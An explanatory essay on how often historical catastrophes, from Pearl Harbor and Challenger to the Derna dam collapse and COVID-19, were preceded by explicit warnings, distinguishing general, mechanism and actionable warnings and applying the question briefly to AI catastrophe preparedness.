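# How often historical catastrophes were preceded by explicit, ignored warnings

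## What does "predicted and ignored" mean?

After a large disaster, investigators and journalists often find someone who had predicted it. Five cases come up especially often. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, four years after the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had named a major hurricane there as one of the three most likely catastrophes facing the country, according to the economics writer Tim Harford's *Why we fail to prepare for disasters* (2020). The operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site might cut off all its electricity, according to the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012). In March 2011, a tsunami destroyed most of the plant's power supply. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, after seals in the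 booster rockets had partly failed on earlier flights and after warnings that cold weather affected them, according to Listverse. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crash of 2008, concluded that financiers and regulators had ignored warnings. In 2019, months before COVID-19 spread around the world, a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank called for better preparation against a "high-impact respiratory pathogen", Harford notes.

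Many people draw a general claim from cases like these: somebody usually predicts a catastrophe, and the people in charge usually ignore the prediction. ThePrint, an Indian news site, has tied the coronavirus to Katrina, Chernobyl and Challenger in this way. The claim is also the subject of Clarke and Eddy's book *Warnings* (2017), and Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, states it in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* as "a regular pattern" of accurate expert warnings that nobody heeds. (Cassandra, in Greek myth, could see the future but could not get anyone to believe her.)

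The claim that a catastrophe was "predicted and ignored" is hard to test because it combines four questions that need separate answers: whether there was a warning, how specific it was, whether it reached someone who could act, and whether the response was inadequate.

A warning is a statement, recorded before the event, that a specific harm may happen. People who could reduce the harm must have received the warning or been able to read it. Much of what turns up after a disaster does not meet this definition. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) argues for a clearer line between actual warnings and mere signs or indications. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's list of red flags consists largely of signs, such as a boom in subprime lending, an unsustainable rise in house prices, and a jump in household mortgage debt. Somebody could have inferred a crash from these facts, but they don't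 show that anybody did. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, and two colleagues studied cases of war and mass atrocity from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020), Meyer reports that the literature often overestimates how many warnings there were and underestimates how hard it is to warn persuasively.

The well-known term "predictable surprise" also covers both disasters that someone predicted and disasters that nobody predicted but leaders could have. *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (Bazerman, 2006) defines it as an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders already had all the information they needed to anticipate it.

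Defenders and critics of the people in charge are most likely to misunderstand each other over how specific a prediction must be. Bazerman counts the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a predictable surprise because hijackers had tried to turn an Air France airliner into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower in 1994, and American officials learned in 1995 of a failed plot to crash a light plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. He grants that nobody knew, and arguably nobody could have known, that terrorists would use four airliners against New York and Washington. But he considers a surprise predictable if people can foresee a large disaster, even without knowing its details. In *Black Swans Like COVID-19 are Predictable*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2020) similarly calls the pandemic, the housing crash and the 2001 attacks "known unknowns", because analysts knew that such things could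 happen, and probably would eventually, but could not give a year.

A general warning names the kind of catastrophe but not how, where or when it will happen. How much those missing details matter depends on the precaution. A general warning of a pandemic is enough to justify stockpiling protective masks, which would be useful in almost any respiratory pandemic, but not enough to make a vaccine against a virus that nobody has identified yet.

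Whether a warning was ignored also depends on who heard it. A published warning may not reach the people it was meant for, and Meyer describes why even delivered warnings get lost. Warnings are rare in an expert's world, but senior officials hear them constantly, from all sides, and usually with a request for money attached, so they learn to look for what the person giving the warning stands to gain. Some experts are also content to be heard and understood, and don't press for anyone to act. A warning can also reach an organisation without reaching a person who has to act on it. At an event that MIT News covered in *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke gave the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company, where a data scientist repeatedly told the firm that hackers could get in, but responsibility for acting was spread over several people.

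Meyer, De Franco and Otto distinguish between warnings that policy-makers ignore, warnings they disbelieve, and warnings they simply do not act on. People usually call all of these "ignored". In this broad sense, a warning is ignored if no adequate protective action follows, whether nobody read it, nobody believed it, or somebody considered it and decided not to act. For example, Ian Boyd, a former scientific adviser to the British government, wrote that officials learned from a pandemic exercise what would help but did not necessarily do it. He said many parts of government judged the policy medicine so strong that "it would be spat out".

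Responses can also start well and lapse. In 2006 California announced a stockpile that was to include 50 million respirator masks and 2,400 portable ventilators. A later governor cut the funding after a recession, and Harford writes that the stockpile was nowhere to be found by the time COVID-19 arrived. California seems neither to have ignored the danger nor to have been prepared for it.

### Four possible outcomes

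The answers to the four questions sort catastrophes into four outcomes. An imaginary dam that bursts in a flood will do to illustrate them.

1. There was no warning at all. Nobody had suggested, anywhere that the dam's owner or the authorities could have seen it, that a dam like this might fail.
2. There was a general warning only. Engineers had written that old dams in the region might not survive a severe flood, without saying which dam or what part of it would give way.
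3. There was a specific warning, and the response fell short. An inspector reported that water would wear away this dam's spillway; the owner believed the report and repaired the spillway, but too weakly or too late.
4. There was a specific warning and no adequate response. The owner received the same report and left it in a drawer, or read it and decided against the expense.

The range runs from "unpredicted" disasters, which people failed to foresee, to "predicted and ignored" ones, which people foresaw and where the whole failure lay in how they responded. People arguing about blame tend to place a disaster near one end or the other. Frankel quotes President Trump calling the pandemic "an unforeseen problem", while Michael Watkins, Bazerman's co-author, described it to Harford as the ultimate predictable surprise. Both men could be partly wrong, because a disaster can also fall between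 the two ends.

Real cases don't always fit neatly into one category. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recounts that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials took this general warning seriously enough to plan for it, but their preparations did not allow for a disease that people spread without symptoms, and the response to COVID-19 suffered as a result.

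### The warning rate and alarm accuracy

"How often" also has two meanings. It can mean the warning rate, P(W|C), which is the share of catastrophes (C) that had a prior warning (W), with the bar read as "given". Or it can mean alarm accuracy, P(C|W), which is the share of warnings that were followed by the catastrophe. A list of disasters that somebody predicted is evidence only about the warning rate.

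You can't infer alarm accuracy from a high warning rate alone. Ralph Gonzalez made this point in a comment on Clarke's article in The Pennsylvania Gazette. He could start a blog for every major city on the planet and forecast an extreme downturn in each. He would be right about a few cities, but nobody should call him a genius. Every slump in those cities would have had a warning, but most of the warnings would be wrong. Conversely, if people warn rarely and only when they are sure, nearly all their warnings may come true while most catastrophes arrive without one.

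Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for turning one conditional probability into the other, shows what is missing. Over any fixed set of occasions, say every city in every year,

P(C|W) = P(W|C) × P(C) / P(W).

Calculating alarm accuracy from the warning rate also requires P(C), how often catastrophes happen, and P(W), how often people issue warnings, including warnings that no catastrophe followed. An inquiry that starts with a disaster and searches earlier records doesn't normally collect either number.

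People often make this mistake. Krämer and Gigerenzer (2005), in *How to Confuse with Statistics*, collected examples from the German press, including a headline warning readers about German tourists. Most of the foreign skiers in accidents at a Swiss resort came from Germany, but so did almost all of the resort's foreign visitors. Professional training does little to prevent the mistake. Krämer and Gigerenzer describe a study in which researchers told German doctors, who had 14 years' experience on average, that a test detects half of all colorectal cancers, and asked how likely a patient who tests positive is to have the disease. The right answer was about 5%, because the cancer was rare and the test also flagged some healthy people. About half of the doctors said 50% or 47%. Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, gave probability problems to 45 participants and found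 that they also tended to answer with the inverse probability.

A warning that leads people to prevent a catastrophe lowers alarm accuracy just as an unfounded warning does, because in both cases no catastrophe follows. A low value therefore does not prove that the people who gave the warnings were careless.

### Reference classes and priors

Using the past to judge a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet requires two more ideas. A prior is the probability assigned to an event before looking at the evidence specific to that case. A reference class is the set of past cases considered similar enough to base that probability on. When a car insurer assesses a new customer, the reference class is other drivers of the same age and district, and their accident rate gives the prior. The insurer then adjusts the estimate up or down based on the customer's own record.

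The choice of reference class can determine the answer. In Frankel's account of the housing crash, the analysts who priced American mortgage securities in 2006 relied on the recent history of American house prices, which had never fallen in nominal terms over that period, so they in effect treated a fall as impossible. But house prices had fallen in the United States in the 1930s and in Japan in the 1990s. Including either case would have given a fall, and therefore a crash in the securities, a probability clearly above zero.

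*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that historical rates are a useful starting point even if the present differs greatly from the past, because starting from them forces one to say what is new. For instance, a new technology alone can't justify an estimate far above the historical rate, since people have developed many technologies without a catastrophe of the size in question. Such an estimate has to be based on some more specific feature of the technology.

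The relevant frequency is the share of past catastrophes that fell under each of the four outcomes. We can't estimate it from the five famous cases, because they became famous partly for having had warnings. It is also unclear which class a new kind of disaster belongs to. Floods and earthquakes recur, and people keep records of them, but the failure of a new machine may have no precedent.

### Why people ask this about AI

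An AI catastrophe would be very large-scale harm caused by AI systems or by people's use of them. Whether such harm would more likely arrive unpredicted or after ignored warnings matters now because it suggests which is scarcer, foresight or response. If most past catastrophes surprised everyone, then forecasting, testing and research into unknown dangers deserve the extra effort. If somebody usually gave a usable warning and the people in charge did too little, better forecasts would mostly produce more ignored warnings, and the effort should go to plans, budgets, legal powers, and officials whose job is to act.

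There is evidence that foresight about AI is poor. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* cites forecasts of how well AI systems would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it scored 50.3%. They misjudged the speed of progress, and a person can be wrong by years about when a capability will arrive and still be right about the harm it could do. Bad timing weakens a specific warning more than a general one, because a specific warning has to come early enough for someone to use it.

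Other writers think the response is what is lacking. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers have yet to learn the clear lessons of earlier disasters in complex systems about how organisations perceive and communicate risk. Much of the argument within the AI safety community is about "warning shots", smaller AI failures that might alarm the public before a large one. Holly Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, rejects the hope that such failures will easily win support for regulation. *Preparing for a warning shot* complains that almost nobody is planning what to do when one comes. *Warning shots a theory* is more hopeful. It says that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026, and that the problem is more that people aren't paying attention or don't understand the situation than that they don't care.

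Foresight and response are partly connected, however. Governments now mostly prepare for AI crises by trying to predict them. They rank threats by likelihood and impact, and test new models for dangerous abilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* proposes that they instead decide what they would need to be able to do across a wide range of possible crises. It argues that this is feasible and that accurately comparing the risks is not. If that is right, a general warning is more useful than it seems, because some preparations help even when no one knows which disaster is coming.

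## What counts as a warning?

How many disasters had a warning depends on how specific a warning must be. If it only has to name the kind of disaster, almost every pandemic, flood and financial crash had one, since anyone can say at any time that there will be another pandemic. Predictions as precise as saying that a particular joint will fail below a particular temperature are much rarer, and many of the same disasters had no warning by that standard.

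Whether the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 was preceded by a warning depends on how specific a warning must be. An air attack on the base had been a standard scenario in the US fleet's annual exercises since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and in August 1941 a Honolulu newspaper ran a headline about the danger of an air raid on the island. The Americans had thirteen years' notice if a warning only has to identify the target and the type of attack, but nobody told the commanders in Hawaii that the raid would come on the morning of 7 December.

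### Strategic and tactical warning

Warning is a large part of an intelligence service's job, and most services divide warnings into strategic and tactical ones. Davis (2003), writing for a CIA research centre, defines tactical warning as warning about a specific incident: who will strike, at what target, when and how. Strategic warning is about a change in the level or character of a danger, and it comes well before there are signs of any particular incident. Its purpose is to help officials decide which general threats deserve preparation.

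Davis compares a government to a homeowner who can't know when a burglar will come but can still install lights, good locks and an alarm. He also cites scholars who argue that a well-prepared government that gets no notice of an attack will limit the damage better than an unprepared one that gets notice.

Proctor (2024) reviewed the American literature in *The Warning Renaissance* and found contradictory definitions of "strategic" and "tactical" warning. Some writers call a warning tactical if the attack is imminent or the missiles are already in flight. Others call it strategic if it goes to the president and tactical if it goes to a military commander. Proctor recommends phasing out both terms.

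He also found that most writers consider a warning successful only if it is persuasive enough to produce action. Henry Kissinger, as US national security adviser, reputedly complained to intelligence officers, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." That may be a good standard for an intelligence service, but it can't be used to count ignored warnings, because it would exclude nearly all of them.

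The date is usually the hardest part of a tactical warning to get right. Grabo gives two reasons in *Strategic Warning*, based on long experience as an American intelligence analyst. Armies move most of their troops and supplies weeks or months before an attack, and this movement is easy to see, but the last preparations leave few traces. Attackers also change their plans. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a set date, of which about 44% started late, 5% early and 51% on time.

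Two of her examples from the Second World War show how little a date can matter. Japanese officers in Manchuria watched Soviet forces build up for seven months and correctly concluded that they would attack and would be ready any time after 1 August 1945. They still had no immediate warning of the night of the attack, a week later. The Dutch had an informant high in German counter-intelligence who told them nearly every date Hitler chose for invading their country. Hitler reportedly postponed the invasion 29 times. When the informant gave the right date in May 1940, a week ahead, the Dutch did not even put their forces on alert.

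### Missing information or unconnected dots?

Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer who studies surprise attacks, argues that general warnings don't stop them. In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), he wrote that intelligence has to be "actionable" to be most useful in preventing an attack. He means that the warning must be precise and tactical, and decision-makers must be receptive to it. He reached this view by comparing attacks that succeeded with plots authorities foiled. In START's *Researcher Spotlight*, an interview published by a consortium of terrorism researchers, he said that prevention usually comes from better collection of information rather than an analyst's brilliant insight, and from officials who know their intelligence staff well enough to listen.

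Dahl argues against the 9/11 Commission and scholars such as Amy Zegart. In their view, the government already had the necessary information but failed to "connect the dots" because officials lacked imagination and agencies were badly organised and didn't share what they knew. People had said much the same about Pearl Harbor. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* quotes an official report's judgment that, with more imagination, someone should have identified the base as a likely target.

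Dahl disagrees about Pearl Harbor too. According to a review from Air University Press, he concludes that the Americans lacked tactical intelligence and that decision-makers responded poorly to what intelligence they had. The Navy's later success at codebreaking seems to support him. Within months of the attack, its codebreakers in Hawaii had much better information than anyone had had before Pearl Harbor. They had learned to read part of Japan's naval traffic, and they worked out that the next major attack would be on Midway Island.

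Both sides accept that investigators nearly always find some intelligence in the files after an attack. The political scientist James Wirtz calls this the "first law of intelligence failure". The two sides disagree about whether that intelligence was good enough to act on.

Dahl's method is better than studying failures alone, but his conclusion doesn't apply to every kind of catastrophe. Police can recruit an informant inside a terrorist cell, but they have no equivalent source for earthquakes or epidemics. Dahl also asks what stops an attack, while Davis mainly asks what limits the damage, and a general warning can be enough for that. Receptivity is also hard to define. If the only evidence that officials were receptive is that they acted, no case could disprove the theory.

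Some warnings seem to have failed for reasons other than a lack of detail. Davis thinks that intelligence officers gave strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States before September 2001, and that policy-makers believed it. But the policy-makers didn't take protective measures to match, such as much tougher checks on air passengers. People who insist on specifics can also miss a warning that was already good enough. In August 1968, according to Grabo, American analysts knew that Soviet forces were ready to invade Czechoslovakia, but put off judging whether they would, apparently because they expected more definite evidence. Very little came, and most of it arrived too late.

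*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites an even stronger claim by Douglas Borer and two colleagues. They argue that American intelligence produced unambiguous warnings of the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents and defence chiefs did not widely recognise them because they were pursuing other policies. Grabo, by contrast, writes that US intelligence did not expect the North Korean invasion of June 1950. For at least a year, about one report a month had predicted that the North would attack on a specific date, and she sees no reason why anyone should have given more weight to the one for June. Historians could disagree about whether those reports were a warning or noise.

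### Success and failure by degrees

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that it is a mistake to call a whole warning process a success or a failure, because it can go well at one stage and badly at the next. She grades three dimensions separately:

- The analytical dimension is whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time.
- The process dimension is whether the warning travelled through the organisation to the right people.
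- The political dimension is whether decision-makers took it seriously and considered what to do.

Each dimension gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, or complete failure. Decision-makers can earn a grade of full success without preventing the harm. Ikani considers the American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 a success, even though the invasion went ahead, because the US government received them in time and accepted them.

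Ikani's grading of Russian interference in the 2016 US election shows how much grades on the three dimensions can differ. Dutch intelligence officers got inside a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and alerted the Americans the next year. By summer 2015 the FBI knew that the group had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). Ikani grades the analytical dimension a full success because US agencies noticed the intrusion early and correctly identified who was behind it.

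The FBI's attempt to warn the Democratic National Committee (DNC) that it had been hacked failed badly. In September 2015, an FBI agent rang the DNC's switchboard and asked for its cybersecurity team. There wasn't one, so the operator transferred him to a general help desk. An employee who later took his call wrote only a mild memo, mainly because they doubted the caller was really from the FBI. The FBI then warned more strongly that a DNC computer was sending information to Russia, but nobody told the party's leaders. The DNC didn't cooperate fully until June 2016. In July, WikiLeaks published 20,000 stolen emails.

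Ikani grades the political dimension as moderate. The Obama administration took the threat seriously once the CIA briefed the White House in August, but a Senate committee later found that officials had debated what to do "without truly taking" a course of action.

The grade of full success for analysis may be generous. The agencies had detected hackers stealing information, which governments routinely do to each other. Foreseeing that Russia would use the emails to damage a candidate was a further step, and the FBI's calls, as Ikani describes them, were only about the hacking. Someone who asked whether analysts had warned of the harm that followed would probably give a lower grade. The grades are matters of judgement, and Ikani presents her cases as illustrations. Still, none of the three cases (the other two are Crimea in 2014 and COVID-19 in Britain) gets the same grade on every dimension,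 and a single verdict of "ignored" would hide those differences.

### Should officials have been surprised?

How much one could fairly have expected of the people involved is a separate question. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) address it in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, using six crises, from Rwanda to the rise of Islamic State, and more than 170 interviews. They define surprise as the degree to which people recognise that important events contradict what they had believed. This definition leaves open whether the surprise was excusable. Officials may receive an early, clear warning and still have good reason to be surprised, for instance if it came from someone who had often been wrong or if more authoritative sources contradicted it.

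One proposed framework has six criteria, three for analysts and three for decision-makers. The analysts' criteria are whether the warning was accurate, timely and convincing. The decision-makers' criteria are whether they gave it enough attention and priority, were open to claims that contradicted their views, and accepted sound analysis. They can accept the analysis and still reasonably decide not to act, because another threat is more urgent or no available measure would work. It is much harder to excuse officials who reject good evidence because they can't be bothered to read it, or because believing it would mean admitting an earlier mistake.

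Three attenuating factors then raise or lower the standard:

- **How hard the case was to diagnose.** The killing in Rwanda was extremely fast, and reliable information from remote areas was scarce. In Crimea, Russia sent soldiers without insignia and denied that they were Russian.
- **What capacity already existed.** After the Ukraine crisis many European countries complained that, since the Cold War, they had lost most of their specialists on Russia and people who spoke the language.
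- **The political environment.** European governments were already dealing with the eurozone crisis and the aftermath of the Arab uprisings when the Ukraine crisis began.

The framework has no formula for combining these factors, so two investigators could apply it honestly and still disagree. It does show that "ignored" describes what happened to a warning and doesn't settle who was to blame.

### Three grades of warning

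Three grades, separated by five tests, are enough for counting warnings across many disasters. A *general* warning identifies only the kind of catastrophe. A *mechanism* warning identifies the causal route or weak point through which the harm later came. An *actionable* warning is a mechanism warning that pointed to a feasible measure and reached someone who could act in time.

| Test | General | Mechanism | Actionable |
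|---|---|---|---|
| Did somebody record it before the event? | Required | Required | Required |
| Did the source have relevant evidence? | Required | Required | Required |
| Could the content have been wrong? | Not required | Required | Required |
| Did it reach someone able to act? | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Was a feasible measure available in time? | Not required | Not required | Required |

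The first test is needed because people misremember. Ikani and colleagues point out that analysts may play down how surprised they were, since surprise looks like professional failure, while decision-makers may exaggerate their own surprise to explain why they did nothing. The evidence test rules out lucky guesses, such as a correct prediction from a blogger who forecasts a slump in every city.

The third test separates a mechanism warning from a general one. An undated prediction of another pandemic can never turn out to be wrong, whereas a claim that a joint will fail in the cold would be wrong if the joint held or the machine failed somewhere else.

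A warning that names a mechanism doesn't need a date. Intelligence officers care a great deal about dates because their opponents choose when to attack. An engineer who knows the temperature at which a joint fails doesn't have to predict the day, because a thermometer will show when the joint is at risk. Strategic warnings are mostly general and tactical ones usually name a mechanism, but an engineer's warning can name a mechanism without being tactical.

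The last two tests are about whether anyone could use the warning. The FBI identified the weak point in its early calls to the DNC, but those calls reached a help desk. Ikani notes that warning messages arrived at Pearl Harbor on the morning of the attack, when it may already have been too late for effective military action.

An invented example shows how much depends on the grade. A refrigerated warehouse in a port town uses ammonia as a coolant. One January night the temperature drops to −18 °C, a steel valve cracks, and the gas kills thirty people living nearby. Investigators find two documents. In the first, written seven years earlier, safety inspectors used accident records to argue that an old ammonia plant somewhere in the country would eventually cause a fatal leak. The second is a paper published two years before the leak by a metallurgist who had tested this make of valve and found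 that it could crack below −15 °C. Nobody at the company or the inspectorate had read the paper.

The inspectors gave a general warning and the metallurgist gave a mechanism warning, but nobody gave an actionable one. A journalist could truthfully write that experts had predicted the leak, even though nobody had told the company about the valve. If the metallurgist had sent her paper to the plant manager in October, with the price of a replacement valve, the disaster would have been preceded by all three grades of warning.

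The choice of grade affects totals in the same way. Suppose that of twenty such disasters, all had a general warning, eight had a mechanism warning and three had an actionable one. The warning rate would be 100%, 40% or 15%, depending on the grade, so a single figure is hard to interpret unless the grade is named.

### Lucky predictions and small probabilities

Some predictions come true for the wrong reason. Suppose a local inspector had told the manager to shut the warehouse down because its compressor was about to burst, but the compressor was fine and the valve cracked instead. This counts only as a general warning, because the inspector was right about the kind of harm but wrong about how it would happen. Obeying would still have saved thirty lives, since a plant that had been shut down and drained would have had no gas to leak. That is a reason to favour the shutdown, but it doesn't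 make the prediction more accurate.

A forecast can also be well reasoned but wrong. In September 1962 American analysts wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. According to Davis, they reasoned from what usually happens in such cases, and didn't know how far the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had misunderstood the seriousness of American warnings. The political scientist Robert Jervis, quoted by Ikani, wrote that people can be "right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones". A fair grade for a forecast has to depend on its evidence and reasoning as well as on what happened.

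Warnings of unlikely events are harder to judge. Suppose the metallurgist wrote to the owners of twenty warehouses that each building had a 5% chance of a cracked valve that winter, and her estimate was exactly right. On average, one valve would crack. If the valves fail independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Investigators of a leak would find a mechanism warning addressed to that building, and it would look like a prediction that the owner had ignored. The owners whose valves held might well remember the letter as a false alarm. Alarm accuracy would be only 5%, even though her estimate was correct.

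A single winter therefore can't show whether a 5% warning was good. But other people can check the evidence behind it, in this case by cooling a valve and seeing whether it cracks. A warning of an unlikely event should be graded on its content, provided the source had evidence for the risk and wasn't just saying that anything can happen.

Stating the probability as a number also helps. Ikani and colleagues recall that before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, decision-makers took "fair chance" to mean that success was likely, when it meant a chance of about one in three. Davis wants analysts to choose which threats to warn about more by the damage they could do than by their likelihood. For that reason, analysts studied the threat of a Soviet nuclear attack throughout the Cold War, however unlikely they thought it was.

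## What do surveys of many disasters find?

A few researchers have reviewed many disasters and recorded what people knew beforehand. Depending on the study, somebody had given a warning before all of the disasters, about one in thirty, or none. Much of this variation comes from what each researcher counted as a disaster and as a warning.

### Storms, floods and heatwaves

Coughlan de Perez, Berse and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from the past in moving to the future*, took their cases from EM-DAT, an international disaster database at the Université Catholique de Louvain in Belgium. They picked the six deadliest and the three costliest weather and climate disasters between 2000 and mid-2022. All three of the costliest were storms that hit the United States or Puerto Rico, so they added the three costliest from other countries. They chose all twelve by deaths or cost, so the list isn't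 biased towards disasters that became famous because someone had predicted them.

For each disaster, the researchers read what others had written about it and asked whether people knew the region was at risk, whether anyone forecast the event, whether the forecast reached the public, and whether anyone could respond. They report that forecasts existed in all twelve cases, and that the biggest gaps were in communication and response.

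The deadliest case was Cyclone Nargis, which killed 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008. International forecasters correctly predicted where it would come ashore, and India warned Myanmar's government, but little of this reached the public. Two days before Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, the Philippine weather agency warned of a storm surge, but many residents didn't know what that was. In Somalia, two monitoring services predicted drought and hunger months before the famine of 2011. By then the two largest agencies able to deliver food had pulled out of the country. German authorities issued more than 150 public warnings before the floods of 2021. In a later survey, about a third of respondents said they had received none, and 85% of those who had been warned had not expected very severe flooding.

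Coughlan de Perez and colleagues write "most" in their conclusion, which the evidence supports better than "all twelve". A stricter count would be ten, leaving out the Russian heatwave of 2010 and the Thai flood of 2011. The heatwave killed 56,000 people. Seasonal forecasts had given no strong sign of an extremely hot summer, and although short-term forecasts generally capture Russian heatwaves well, the study cites no particular forecast of this one. Thailand had no real-time flood warning system, and government agencies kept changing their advice. The ten include the Indian flood of 2013, when forecasters predicted "extremely heavy rains" a day ahead but didn't indicate which parts of the state of Uttarakhand would suffer.

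It is also not very surprising that forecasts existed, because global weather models cover the whole planet and will produce some forecast before almost any storm. The amount of notice people got is more informative. It ranged from 24 hours in Uttarakhand and 54 hours for Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico to several months in Somalia.

A weather forecast gives a place and a time, so it is much more specific than a general warning. But it predicts only the weather, and people may die from something the forecaster never considered, such as a dam failure.

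### The dams above Derna

Two dams above the Libyan city of Derna burst on the night of 10 September 2023, during Storm Daniel. The disaster came a year after the study, so it can serve as a small test of its result. *Medicane Daniel*, by Hewson, Ashoor and colleagues, puts the deaths at between 5,000 and 15,000. It also describes the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the outcomes vary. Seven days ahead, about 40% of the runs had a storm of this kind over or near northern Libya, with very heavy rain. Two days ahead, a flood model gave roughly a 70% chance of severe flooding in the valley above Derna, though the outcomes ranged from a dry riverbed to an enormous flood.

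Libya's own weather service also warned of heavy rain and floods 72 hours ahead, by email to all government authorities and through the media, according to WMO's *Libya floods show need for multi-hazard early warnings, unified response* (2023). The authorities in the east declared a state of emergency, but nobody evacuated the city. *Libya floods* (Eddeb and Mhawach, 2023) reports that the authorities enforced a curfew. The head of the WMO, the UN's weather agency, said that an evacuation could have prevented most of the deaths, according to Middle East Eye's *Most deaths from Libya floods were avoidable, says UN*.

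So far this matches the pattern in the twelve earlier disasters. However, the Libyan warnings did not mention the dams, and the flood model did not allow for a dam collapse. *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster*, a study based on satellite data and flood simulations, estimates that the dams' failure increased the damage nearly 20-fold compared with a valley that had no dams.

Abdelwanees Ashoor, a civil engineer at a Libyan university and a co-author of the forecasting study, had also warned about the dams, which he had researched for 17 years. In Ashoor (2022), *Estimation of the surface runoff depth of Wadi Derna Basin*, which a Libyan journal accepted in November 2022, he calculated that the rains of 1945 had sent about 53 million cubic metres of water down the valley, more than twice what the two dams could hold. Water Power Magazine reported after the flood that he had warned of a possible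 disaster if nobody maintained them.

Ashoor's warning covered only the mechanism, and the weather service's covered only the date. Anyone who combined them on 8 September would have had an actionable warning and two days to move people out of the valley. It isn't clear that anyone in charge did so, or that the weather warnings reached everyone who needed them.

Acting on Ashoor's paper alone might not have saved the city. Another reconstruction, *How extreme rainfall and failing dams unleashed the Derna flood disaster*, found that even sound dams would have given minimal protection against so much water. Hewson and colleagues estimate that the runoff was about three times the dams' capacity and consider a collapse almost inevitable. They also think such rain falls much less often than once a century, whereas *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster* estimates an interval of only a few decades,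 which would give the planners much less excuse.

### Industrial accidents

No public service forecasts accidents in factories and mines the way weather services forecast storms. The British sociologist Barry Turner looked for what usually precedes them, and based his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) on 84 official British accident reports. He divided the development of a disaster into six stages, which the retrospective *Barry Turner* (2023) describes:

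1. People share certain beliefs about the dangers around them and take precautions to match.
2. Events that don't fit those beliefs build up, and nobody notices them or sees what they mean. Turner called this the incubation period.
3. Some incident sets off the accident and exposes the gap in the precautions.
4. The disaster begins.
5. People rescue survivors and make quick changes to how they understand the danger.
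6. After an inquiry, people revise their beliefs and rules more thoroughly.

The incubation period can last for years. Turner gave several reasons why people miss what is happening. They may hold rigid beliefs about what can go wrong, or focus on a visible problem that hides a larger one. They may dismiss complaints from outsiders, not follow safety rules that are outdated or that they don't know about, or be reluctant to fear the worst. Information can also get lost when many people each hold a small part of it.

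Turner's research supports the claim that signs of a disaster usually existed beforehand, which is weaker than the claim that somebody predicted it. His definition of the incubation period included only events that people missed or misperceived. If an incident's only cause was a bad response to a recognised warning, he thought it more likely to be an ordinary accident than a disaster. People sometimes take his work, however, as evidence that organisations ignore warnings. The psychologist James Reason, for example, summarised the incubation period as a time when "warning signs are ignored or misunderstood".

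The difference between a sign and an explicit warning matters because a sign still needs someone to interpret it. Suppose a pressure gauge at a chemical works sticks twice, and a tank later explodes. Before the explosion, the stuck gauge could have meant a faulty gauge, a blocked pipe or nothing much. Investigators know which it was because they know that the tank exploded. If a fitter had written to the manager that the pipe was blocked and the tank might burst, the manager could have sent someone to check without having to interpret the gauge. A manager who ignores that letter is much more to blame than one who misreads a gauge.

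Counting signs as warnings would also push the warning rate close to 100%, because signs such as stuck gauges are common even in plants that never explode. The sociologist Charles Perrow complained that accident investigators examine only the systems that failed, and not similar ones that didn't. This selection on the outcome affects all these surveys to some degree.

The outsiders' complaints are the closest thing to real warnings in Turner's account, since somebody did object that something was dangerous. But his incubation period includes both complaints that managers dismissed and gauges that nobody thought about. Calculating a warning rate from the 84 reports would require rereading them to separate the two.

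### Surprise attacks

Spies and intelligence analysts do try to predict attacks, and there are more cases to count. In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) collected every case he knew of in which strategic surprise or deception opened a war, campaign or major battle between 1914 and 1968. He searched the histories of sixteen wars and found 68 cases, and the attacker achieved strategic surprise in 61 of them. Whaley also described 47 smaller operations that involved surprise or deception, and listed 53 that involved neither.

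Whaley found "more-or-less specific warnings" in every case he studied, and concluded that even good secrecy had never left a victim with no warning at all. This fits Wirtz's "first law of intelligence failure". But Whaley gave six criteria for choosing his cases and none for what counts as a warning, and "more-or-less specific" could include quite vague ones.

Maxim Litvinov, on his way to Washington as the new Soviet ambassador, stopped in Honolulu two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. He supposedly told senior American officers that Japan might be planning war and might strike Honolulu. Whaley, who recounts the story, considers it questionable because it comes mainly from Litvinov's biographer. Even if it is true, he thinks the warning was too vague, and its source too suspect, for anyone to take much notice.

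His figures on what the victims got wrong are more useful. In the strategic cases, they misjudged the place of the attack 75% of the time, its date 73% and its strength 60%. They were wrong about whether an attack would come at all only 46% of the time. So in slightly more than half of these cases, the victims seem to have accepted the general warning but got the details wrong.

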